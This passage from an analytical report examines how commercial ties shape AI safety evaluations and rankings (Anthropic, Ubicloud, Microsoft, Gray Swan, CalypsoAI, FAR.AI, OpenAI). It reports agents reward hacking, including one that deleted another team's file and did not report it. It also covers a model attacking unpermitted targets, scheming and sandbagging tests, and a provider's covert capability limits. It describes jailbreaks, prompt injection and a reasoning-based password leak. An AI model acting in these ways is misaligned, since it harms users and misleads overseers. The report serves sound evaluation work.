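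Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the API to benchmark Claude and test its safety, but it did not answer WIRED's question about whether and how the cutoff would affect that work. The promise is also hard to apply, because the same comparison can reveal a safety problem and help a rival improve its product.

A third dispute, in June 2026, concerned limits that customers would not be able to see. Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Willison preserved the card's wording, including the statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

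That average may be a poor measure of the effect on evaluators. How well a model can speed up AI research is an important safety question, and a test of it would consist largely of the requests that the limits targeted. An evaluator could have measured a weakened model without knowing it. Will Brown, research lead at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, warned that hidden limits could hinder outside testing firms, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

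Anthropic defended the secrecy by saying that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around, so the company can aim it more narrowly. After an outcry from researchers, it apologized and made the limits visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, two days after the launch, says the safeguard now blocks a flagged request or passes it to an older Opus model. As a result of the change, the safeguard catches more harmless requests.

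Visible safeguards can still make testing difficult. Fable 5 also refused many questions on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable refused, and 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Vals AI could publish both scores only because it could see the refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

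None of these disputes began with a safety finding, and there seems to be no public case of a provider punishing a business customer for publishing one. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, a general statement that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws.

The lack of a known case of retaliation is only moderately reassuring. A lost discount or a late invitation to test a new model would probably never become public, and customers who fear retaliation may withhold findings that would provoke it. But Anthropic's quick reversal over Fable 5 suggests that bad publicity harms a provider, and punishing a customer for an accurate safety report would probably attract a lot of it.

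### What the terms of service forbid

Provider terms can make retaliation easier because they give the provider other grounds for ending access. In 2025, WIRED quoted Anthropic's commercial terms as barring customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service" and from reverse engineering it. According to the 2026 system card, using Claude to develop competing models still violates the company's terms.

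The phrase "competing product" could cover many paying customers. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Code, and some of its customers sell coding tools. A provider that disliked a customer's safety report could cite the competition clause without mentioning the report. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a customer's lawyer would have to consider the risk.

Other terms restrict testing directly. Stanford HAI's researchers reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside evaluation. Company rules did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick the model past its safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. A customer that attacks a model before building on it may be breaking its contract, and publishing the results would provide evidence of the breach. Some traditional software licenses go further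 and forbid customers to publish any benchmark results.

The researchers propose a safe harbor, a commitment that people who test a model in good faith will not face suspension or legal action. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have something similar. Many companies promise not to pursue them, there are established norms for reporting flaws, and the US Justice Department provides some legal protection. AI developers took a partial step in July 2023, when several promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By February 2025, Stanford HAI judged that they had kept this promise unevenly.

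At the end of 2026, a legal safe harbor for AI safety research still appears to be a proposal. It would protect a company that depends on a model provider less than it would protect an academic. It could stop the provider from closing an account over a test, but it would not require the provider to renew the company's discount, offer it early access or quote it at the provider's next launch.

### Ubicloud's study of open-weight models

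A hosting company depends less on a model's developer when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer can't easily take back a copy the host already has, so the host has almost no access to lose and can criticize the model fairly freely, although it may still want customers to run the model on its machines.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares these three open models with Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud commissioned the study from Superagent.sh and published it in July. Ubicloud sells cloud services, has written about serving language models and has promoted an open-source alternative to ChatGPT Enterprise, so it would probably gain if more companies ran open models on rented hardware. The researchers accessed the models through other companies' services, not Ubicloud's.

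In the first of the study's two stages, the researchers ran public benchmarks in five areas and weighted them equally in a score out of 100. The areas were refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting prompt injection, protecting secrets, and staying faithful to a source. In the second stage, an AI agent running on another model, GLM-5.2, invented attacks on each model and changed its approach when they failed. The agent also read the model's reasoning, which some services return alongside the answer. An attack counted as successful only if it worked again on a second run and passed a review meant to exclude false alarms. The second score is 100 minus the percentage of attack ideas that worked, averaged over the five areas.

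| Model | Public benchmarks | Adaptive attacks | Attack ideas that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Claude's lead in the second stage is too large to be chance. If the attack ideas were independent, Claude's 6 out of 60 would fit a true rate of about 5% to 20%, and Kimi's 27 out of 64 would fit about 31% to 54%. The order of the three open models is much less certain. Ubicloud warns against treating the second score as a precise ranking, because the agent chose different attacks for each model and would choose others on a rerun.

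Ubicloud's own figures contradict its further claim that the open models' scores fell far more than Claude's in every area. DeepSeek's score for resisting prompt injection fell only from 59.0 to 58.3, while Claude's fell from 100 to 75. Kimi's score for staying faithful to a source fell about as little as Claude's. Subtracting one stage's score from the other is also questionable, because the first mostly reflects performance on fixed prompts, while the second reflects the success of ideas that an attacker chose because they seemed promising.

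Many of the open models' failures were in their reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek's instructions contained a password that it must never reveal in its final answer. The attacker asked it to compare a new password with the old one in its reasoning and reply with only a status word. DeepSeek complied, and its reasoning contained the password. This is a danger for a business that shows or stores the reasoning, and tests that grade only the answer would miss it. But DeepSeek followed the literal rule, so counting the result as a failure is a judgment call. The comparison with Claude also depends on how fully each service returns its model's reasoning, which Ubicloud does not report.

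The study mainly recommends guardrails, which are filters placed around a model and trained for its particular weaknesses, and alarming results would help to sell them. Ubicloud argues that Claude did better mainly because Anthropic surrounds it with such filters, and that "purpose-built guardrails" could narrow the gap for open models. It describes building them as a possible next step and suggests adding local languages for governments and companies that want to control their own AI.

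The experiment only weakly supports the recommendation, because Ubicloud never tested an open model with a guardrail added. Ubicloud concedes that it measured the gap and not its cause, but then concludes that most of the safety comes from the guardrails. Its main evidence is a separate Anthropic test in which filters cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%.

According to Anthropic's system card, the blocking filters on all its recent frontier models target chemical and biological misuse. Such filters would not obviously protect a password or stop a model from accepting a doctored encyclopedia entry. In one of Ubicloud's own examples, Claude's reasoning shows it noticing instructions hidden in a document and deciding to ignore them. This suggests that Claude's training explains at least part of its lead. Guardrails may still help open models, but this study doesn't show how much.

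Ubicloud acknowledges that Opus 4.8, the model that came first in its comparison, also helped run the study and write it up through Claude Code. The attacking agent used a different model, and most of the public benchmarks have their own graders, which limits the opportunity for favoritism. But Ubicloud does not say which model, if any, checked the second-stage findings for false alarms, and a lenient reviewer at that step could have changed the result.

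### Microsoft's ranking of the models it sells

Microsoft depends less on any one supplier than a start-up does, because its Azure cloud offers models from many. But it earns money when customers decide that a model is safe enough to use, and it shows them the ranking close to the point of sale. The leaderboard was still in preview in spring 2026. According to Microsoft, customers could sort models by safety, compare up to three side by side, and press a button to deploy one.

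Microsoft bases its main safety score on a mild test. It sends models the harmful requests in the public HarmBench collection without any technique for getting past a refusal, but still calls the result an attack success rate. Most current models do well on such requests. In Ubicloud's study, three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench's prompts, but two of those three later failed against more than 40% of the adaptive attack ideas. A direct-request test can identify a model with weak refusals, as it did with DeepSeek, but it provides little information about the others.

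Testing with direct requests instead of attacks suits a company that sells all the models, since it makes most of them look safe and offends few suppliers. The choice also has an innocent explanation, which is that direct requests are easy to run on a large catalog and to repeat, while good attacks need constant updating. Microsoft also turns off its own filters for the HarmBench test, which makes the comparison between models fairer, even though leaving them on would be an easy way to improve the scores.

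Two of Microsoft's other safety rankings measure knowledge and recognition rather than refusal. One scores how much a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with more knowledge counting as worse, so a very capable model may rank badly even if it never shares what it knows. The other scores how well a model recognizes hateful text, which doesn't show whether the model would write any.

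Microsoft's choice of models may matter more than its choice of tests. It prioritizes models that Azure sells directly, and many others in the catalog have no published results. Microsoft also says that it has evaluated the directly sold models against its own responsible AI standards but has not evaluated the rest, including Anthropic's. Customers who prefer a model with a Microsoft safety check will therefore lean toward the ones Microsoft sells itself, whether or not those are safer. Customers can still rerun the HarmBench tests, because the prompts are public, and add the attacks that Microsoft left out.

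## Security companies and ranking businesses that score the models

Unlike Microsoft, security companies earn money from customers who doubt that a model is safe enough to use. Several publish rankings of the models their products protect. Some also sell testing to model providers, which gives them opposing incentives like Gray Swan's.

### Worried buyers and contented labs

The most that a sensible buyer will pay for a guardrail in a year is roughly

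r × p × L

where p is the probability that the unprotected model causes a serious incident that year, L is the cost of the incident, and r is the share of incidents that the guardrail prevents. If an incident costs $1 million and the guardrail prevents 80% of them, the buyer should pay up to $80,000 when p is 10%, but only $8,000 when p is 1%. Few buyers can estimate p themselves, and a security company's published tests may be the best evidence they have. The seller profits from any choice that raises the estimate.

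Selling tests to providers creates the opposite pressure. Providers buy tests partly to find weaknesses before attackers do, and they want to hear about those weaknesses privately. They also want good results to show customers and regulators. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers labs findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a model to the public. A provider that dislikes its place in a public ranking can buy its next tests from another company.

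These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. A ranking can please both groups if the paying labs' models are near the top and the models that companies download and run themselves are near the bottom, because those companies are likely to buy guardrails. Such a ranking may also be accurate, since labs that pay for a lot of testing probably have safer models, and a downloaded model comes without its maker's filters.

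Lab clients are probably worth more to Gray Swan than their fees. The company had just over 20 customers in May 2026, and the funding announcement by Link cites 11 recent system cards that mention its work. In the same announcement, a Gray Swan investor presents the labs' trust as a reason for other businesses to buy. Losing a well-known lab as a client could therefore hurt guardrail sales.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

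Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, covering hazards from chemical weapons to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

The benchmark that drew the most press attention measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using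 and did not report it.

Five repeats of 25 scenarios make at least 125 runs per model. The actual number is probably higher, because some published scores, such as 4.1%, don't match any whole number of runs out of 125. But 125 is close enough to show how uncertain the scores are. The third column of the table is calculated as if every run were independent. The fourth is calculated as if each scenario had been run only once, because repeats of a scenario may nearly always turn out the same way.

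| Model | Runs with cheating | 95% range, 125 runs | 95% range, 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.1–4.4% | 0–15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.8–9.2% | 1–20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.4–14% | 2–25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 42–60% | 33–69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 54–71% | 43–79% |

Gray Swan publishes its own ranges. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives it a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as the one in the third column.

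The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.3 percentage points. With 125 independent runs each, the 95% range for that gap is about −0.5 to 7 points, so chance could explain it. Chance could also explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. The choice of scenarios matters just as much, because an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Replacing a single scenario could therefore erase OpenAI's lead.

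Chance can't explain the gap between the leaders and the bottom two models, although it could explain which of those two came last. The pattern by company is also fairly strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven lowest-scoring models. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

### Gray Swan's ties to the labs it ranks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use Gray Swan's platform, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead the reward-hacking test. The tracker's changelog for December 2, the day after the launch, includes an unexplained "Meta credit on Reward Hacking". Meta may have helped write the scenarios, paid for some of the runs or contributed in a smaller way. Helping write the scenarios would matter most, because Meta would then know the contents of a test that its competitors can't see.

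The same changelog entry adds prompt-injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The changelog doesn't explain the label, but Cygnet is the name of a Gray Swan product and the company sells safety training for models with downloadable weights, so the entry probably refers to a Nemotron that Gray Swan has modified. If so, the company is grading its own product on its own private test, next to the model that product is meant to improve. Attackers broke the ordinary Nemotron within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, the worst result in the prompt-injection ranking, so the Cygnet version has room to show a large improvement.

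Gray Swan has a more personal tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Kolter was joining its board, and the next month that Kolter would chair the board's safety and security committee. If Kolter still holds a position at OpenAI, the chief scientist of the company that ranks OpenAI's agents first also helps oversee OpenAI's safety work. That tie should be disclosed with the scores even if Kolter had no part in producing them.

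Gray Swan has applied a strict standard to personal ties. In a statement about the California safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, Gray Swan (2024) announced that its adviser Dan Hendrycks, who was associated with the bill, would give up a financial stake in the company to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company also said that it was not an AI compliance auditor and would not become one. The tracker doesn't break that promise, because a public ranking isn't a compliance audit. But ranking one's own customers creates a stronger appearance of conflict than an adviser's link to a bill on which the company took no position.

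Paying clients could also gain an advantage without any favoritism in the scoring. Gray Swan offers to compare successive versions of a lab's unreleased model and to test resistance to indirect prompt injection, which one of the tracker's benchmarks also measures. A client can find its model's weak points, fix them and release the version that does best. If the fixes work against attackers generally, the public benefits and the higher rank is deserved. But if they work mainly against Gray Swan's style of attack, the rank will overstate the client's safety relative to providers that test elsewhere.

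Clients can influence the grading as well. *gray swan*, a page of online notes on tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, records that Gray Swan and Anthropic together found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark on which that model did best. Correcting errors is good practice, but an AI lab will look hardest for the errors that hurt its own score. The corrections are fair to Anthropic's competitors only if Gray Swan regrades every model by the same rules and also checks for errors that raised Anthropic's score.

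### What protects the tracker from bias

Gray Swan's main defense is that it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the results. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's launch report, relays both points. According to Faisal, the company also has written rules on conflicts of interest.

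Because the tracker is self-funded, no provider buys its entry. This is a real safeguard, but a provider unhappy with its score could still stop buying other services. The tracker is also not entirely separate from lab money. Its attacks come from the Arena, Gray Swan's public competition for breaking models, and Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* in October 2026 that "leading AI labs" were helping to provide the prize money for a $300,000 challenge.

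Gray Swan says it publishes every result for a model. If it does, it can't run several tests and drop the ones that embarrass a client. It also releases the data for each model and environment for free, so outsiders can recompute the averages with different weights. In the Arena, participants attack models without knowing whose they are, so they can't go easier on a company they favor. Gray Swan keeps a changelog and invites people to report errors.

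Simple favoritism toward business partners would not have produced Gray Swan's prompt injection ranking. Nvidia's model came last, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. Two Google models had the best scores, Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, although Gray Swan's funding announcement doesn't name Google among its platform's users.

Keeping test items private prevents providers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair or whether Gray Swan developed them mostly on one company's agents. Coverage is also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra's report has 16 results while Gemini 4 Neon's has 8, and only 20 models have a reward-hacking score. An outside reviewer with access to the private items and records of the runs could settle most of these doubts.

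Press coverage has mostly omitted these details. Whitehead (2026), for example, called the tracker "independent" in the headline *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That is accurate in the sense that no provider controls the tracker, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that Gray Swan has no financial interest in how the providers react.

### Artificial Analysis and its industry partners

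Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, released a safety index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five tests, which send models both harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. If the tests used only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

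Artificial Analysis developed the index's list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organizations. The partners include model makers such as AI21 and Naver and security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Gray Swan, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They helped choose which harms the index covers first, and it leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right answer depends on judgment or context. This is a reasonable place to start, but a model could rank first and still deceive its users.

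One component, FORTRESS, comes from a partner. Scale Labs' *Fortress* presents it as a test of risks to national security and public safety. Meta, which owns part of Scale, also makes models and so has a stake in the rankings. Its interest is indirect, and the four other tests reduce its possible effect on the rankings.

The test conditions probably affect the ranking more than the partnerships do. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, where the provider's filters may be running, and tests downloadable models on its own machines without filters. It says this is how a determined attacker could use each model. The choice makes sense for studying misuse, since an attacker can run a downloaded model without filters. But a bank that deploys a downloaded model for its customers can add filters, so the comparison is too harsh on downloadable models for the bank's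 purposes. The method benefits partners that sell filters but hurts partners that make downloadable models, such as Nvidia, so it isn't clear that anyone chose it for commercial reasons.

### CalypsoAI's moving scale

CalypsoAI (2025), now part of the security company F5, published monthly rankings of how well models resist attack and also offered a product that attacks its customers' AI systems. The company says on its leaderboard page that the world's major models are vulnerable and that "we've proven it". The page shows only the ten best models, and the company directs readers to its product to find out which attacks work on a particular model.

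CalypsoAI changed its attacks regularly, so its scores from different months are hard to compare. In August 2025 it introduced a set of 10,000 attack prompts written by AI agents, and the average score fell by 12.5% even though nobody had weakened the models. Earlier that year, when the average fell by about 4%, the company acknowledged that its improved attacks might be part of the reason. After a further fall of about 6%, it concluded that developers were putting performance ahead of security.

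CalypsoAI did have better evidence for that conclusion. In a single edition, GPT-4o scored 67 and the newer GPT-4.1 scored 51, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94 and its successor, 3.7 Sonnet, scored 88. Comparing scores within one edition avoids the problem of changing attacks. The trend didn't last, as the average score rose by about 7% in the next edition and GPT-5 scored 82.34 in September.

A high security score can also reflect a model's limitations. The smallest of the three GPT-5 models scored highest, and CalypsoAI said this was because small models cannot follow a complicated attack. A buyer who chose the small model for its security might lose that advantage with a more capable successor.

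### A perfect score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet received its score of 88 within months of a perfect score from Holistic AI, a London risk and compliance firm. *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in Fortune's AI newsletter, reported that none of the firm's 37 jailbreak prompts had worked. Holistic AI then sent 200 more prompts on sensitive subjects and judged every answer safe. Its report, which it gave exclusively to the newsletter, praised the model's "flawless adversarial resistance".

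If the prompts are treated as independent, zero failures out of 37 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and zero out of 200 with a rate of up to about 1.5%. The evidence for a lead over OpenAI's o1 was weaker still. Both models blocked all 37 jailbreaks, and o1 gave unsafe answers to four of the 200 further prompts (2%). If the two models were equally safe, all four unsafe answers would come from the same model about one time in eight.

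The test was better at identifying weak models. DeepSeek R1 blocked only 12 of the 37 jailbreaks and Grok-3 blocked one, and those gaps are much too large to be chance. But the prompts included well-known tricks such as "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to ignore its rules. A provider could have trained its model against these tricks, so blocking them is weak evidence that the model would block a new attack.

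Lazzaro's article calls the audit independent and mentions no business between Holistic AI and Anthropic, and there is no evidence that Anthropic paid for it. Holistic AI still stood to gain publicity, because a perfect score for a model released the week before is news. Even an evaluator with no tie to any provider can have this incentive to publish extreme results, good or bad.

CalypsoAI, which gave the lower score, had a reason to find faults. But it ranked Anthropic's models first overall and compared 3.7 Sonnet unfavorably with an older Claude, so bias against Anthropic is a poor explanation for the score. CalypsoAI suggested that Anthropic had made 3.7 Sonnet slightly easier to attack by training it to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company also reported that it could use AI agents to extract hidden instructions and personal data from every model it tested this way.

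### A nonprofit's price list

FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose leaderboard gives the price of attacks in dollars, does not offer guardrails for sale in that announcement, and none of the models it ranks are its own. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The price is what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

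If testing a candidate attack costs c dollars and a fraction q of candidates are universal, the expected cost of finding a universal attack is about c/q. For example, if each test costs 50 cents and one candidate in a hundred works, the expected cost is $50. When no candidate works, the researchers can only estimate a minimum, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists the price for the two strongest models only as above $14,000. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one that worked for hacking alone cost $24.

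This method shows how much effort an attack takes, which a percentage doesn't. But it depends on FAR.AI's software, and the organization says an expert attacker could do much better. FAR.AI also has its own interests. The announcement promotes a safety standard that FAR.AI wrote and doesn't name the organization's funders, and a nonprofit that warns of danger may attract more donations when the danger looks serious. However, FAR.AI has no obvious financial reason to rank any of the four models above the others.

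### Where the rankings agree

*AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first on safety in late 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro behind other leading models. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ranked GPT-5.2 first on standard safety tests, with 91.59% safe answers, and Gemini 3 Pro close behind with 88.06%.

| Evaluator | Main interest | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
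| Holistic AI, in Lazzaro, 2025 | Sells testing and compliance services | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 | Grok-3, DeepSeek R1 |
| CalypsoAI, 2025 | Sells attack testing | Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 | Grok 4, Mistral's models |
| CAIS, 2025 | Nonprofit | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | Nonprofit with its own standard | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gray Swan, cheating, 2026 | Sells guardrails, and tests for labs | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
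| Gray Swan, prompt injection, 2026 | Same | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Grok did badly in four of these rankings, across four versions of the model, and also in Cisco's study. The evaluators include a nonprofit, companies that sell AI security and one that has Grok's rivals as clients. No single commercial tie could explain all of these results, so the finding that Grok has had weaker safeguards than Claude or GPT is solid. Claude's and GPT's high rankings have similar support, although the rankings differ on which of the two is safer.

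Gemini's ranking varies by test. It was among the best at resisting prompt injection, easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, and close to the top on XSafeAI's standard questions. The results differ partly because the tests used different versions of Gemini and attacks of varying difficulty. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), the paper behind XSafeAI's ranking, found that every model did much worse under attack than on standard tests.

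Agreement among these companies is weaker evidence about downloadable models. Gray Swan and CalypsoAI both found them less secure than the leading closed models, but both sell security products and could sell more if buyers believed this. A study that Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent.sh found the same. Ubicloud would probably lose business if buyers avoided open models, which makes the result a little more persuasive, although the study also recommends guardrails. FAR.AI's ranking can't be used to check the finding because it covers only closed models. The finding is still plausible, since downloadable models usually run without a provider's filters, but there are exceptions. Microsoft's small downloadable model Phi-4 scored 81.44 in CalypsoAI's ranking, nearly as high as GPT-5.

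Shared influences make evaluators more likely to all be wrong together. Suppose four evaluators each have a 20% chance of putting two models in the wrong order. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If half of each evaluator's risk instead comes from a flaw they all share, such as relying on the same public jailbreaks, that chance rises to about 10%, and adding a fifth evaluator with the same flaw barely reduces it.

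These evaluators share risk categories, people and data. Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis index sort general risks into nearly the same five areas, and Gray Swan helped with both. Hendrycks, the adviser who gave up a stake in Gray Swan, has led the Center for AI Safety. CalypsoAI used Artificial Analysis' scores to measure models' capabilities. These links make the six rankings less independent of one another, though they don't imply coordination.

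Agreement between rankings also doesn't show that the top-ranked model is safe. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four companies for a similar kind of cheating, and a Claude model had the lowest rate, 0%. But Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found cheating on hacking tasks in all five leading models it tested.

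OpenAI's record also varies with the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test, with OpenAI's filters for hacking turned off, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets it had no permission to attack more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the newer model may behave well on Gray Swan's everyday tasks and still attack forbidden targets when someone asks it to hack.

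## Evaluations by rivals and by firms that rivals own or fund

When buyers worry about one AI company's models, some switch to a rival provider. Rivals therefore have a stronger commercial reason to look for faults in those models than anyone else, including security companies, which gain from worry about AI models in general. Rivals also have the attack tools, computing power and experienced staff to find those faults. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) credits the intense rivalry between the two companies with bringing on the generative AI boom sooner.

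The same motive gives a rival a reason to exaggerate another company's faults. It can attack that company's model harder than its own, or describe a minor fault as a serious one. Drug companies face a similar temptation when they test their product against a competitor's. The company being tested has the skill and the motive to rerun the test and publish any error, but this threat restrains the rival only if the rival releases its prompts and grading rules. A rival's private test therefore deserves much less trust than one that anybody can repeat.

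### Why mutual testing can make rivals lenient

Two labs that test each other both have a reason to hold back damaging findings, because each can hurt the other. Suppose that a lab gains g by publishing a damaging finding about its rival and loses h when the rival publishes one about it, and that each exchange is followed by another with probability d. Suppose also that once either lab publishes a damaging finding, both do so in every later exchange.

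A lab that breaks the silence gains g at once and then g − h in each later exchange. Adding these up, it does better by staying silent when

g ≤ d × h

For example, if a damaging finding is worth $2 million to the lab that publishes it and costs the other $5 million, a lab does at least as well by staying silent when the chance of another exchange is 40% or more. A permanent testing program could therefore produce more leniency than a single exchange. This would not require an agreement, since each lab could choose milder tests on its own. The formula leaves out honesty and assumes that nobody else will find the fault. Silence is worth less if an outside researcher is likely to report the same problem a month later.

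### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange of August 2025

On August 27, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models. All the models were already public. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used Claude through the public API, usually with reasoning turned on.

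| OpenAI's test | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude | The automatic grader made more errors on Claude |
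| Avoiding false statements | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements | The models could not browse the web |
| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse | Results varied a lot between scenarios |

The scheming test used 13 scenarios in which an AI agent faced conflicting goals and could lie or deliberately underperform. Average rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

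The jailbreak test is the most informative about conflicts of interest, because its errors favored the company running it. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or by asking how people did the harmful thing in the past. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, as judged by an automatic grader. This is a reasonable way to measure the worst case, but it magnifies grading errors. If a model answered all 1,200 prompts safely and the grader wrongly marked 12 answers as completely harmful, the average score would be 0.99 out of 1 over all the answers but 0.90 over the worst 120.

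After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. The grader often missed refusals in which the model politely redirected the user. For example, when a landlord wanted to hide discrimination, Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a failure. OpenAI published this explanation with the scores, which a company that wanted to exaggerate the gap would not have done.

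OpenAI also chose the 60 questions to cover what its own policies prohibit. When a prompt asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, both Claude models described the history and added that understanding it helps people resist such tactics. OpenAI presents this as a representative failure, but a company with a different policy might accept the answer. Even with accurate grading, the test would partly measure how closely Claude follows OpenAI's rules.

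OpenAI usually tested Claude with reasoning on, which sometimes made it look worse. Opus 4 did worse on the scheming test with reasoning on than with it off, and the Claude models did worse with it on in one of the jailbreak tests. OpenAI published results for both settings.

Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's models were also mixed. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's criticisms matched its own research priorities and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was much better in several of these areas.

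Both companies were fairly candid about the limits of their evaluations. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. It also warned against sweeping claims. Anthropic said its tests covered difficult simulated situations, not ordinary use, and that "designing these scenarios involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

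The two companies' published findings show no obvious exaggeration or leniency. Each company reported tests on which its rival did better, and OpenAI gave reasons to discount part of its own lead. But each also chose its own tests, and readers can't tell whether either left out a damaging result. The stakes were also low, since no release depended on the findings.

### A second agreement that failed

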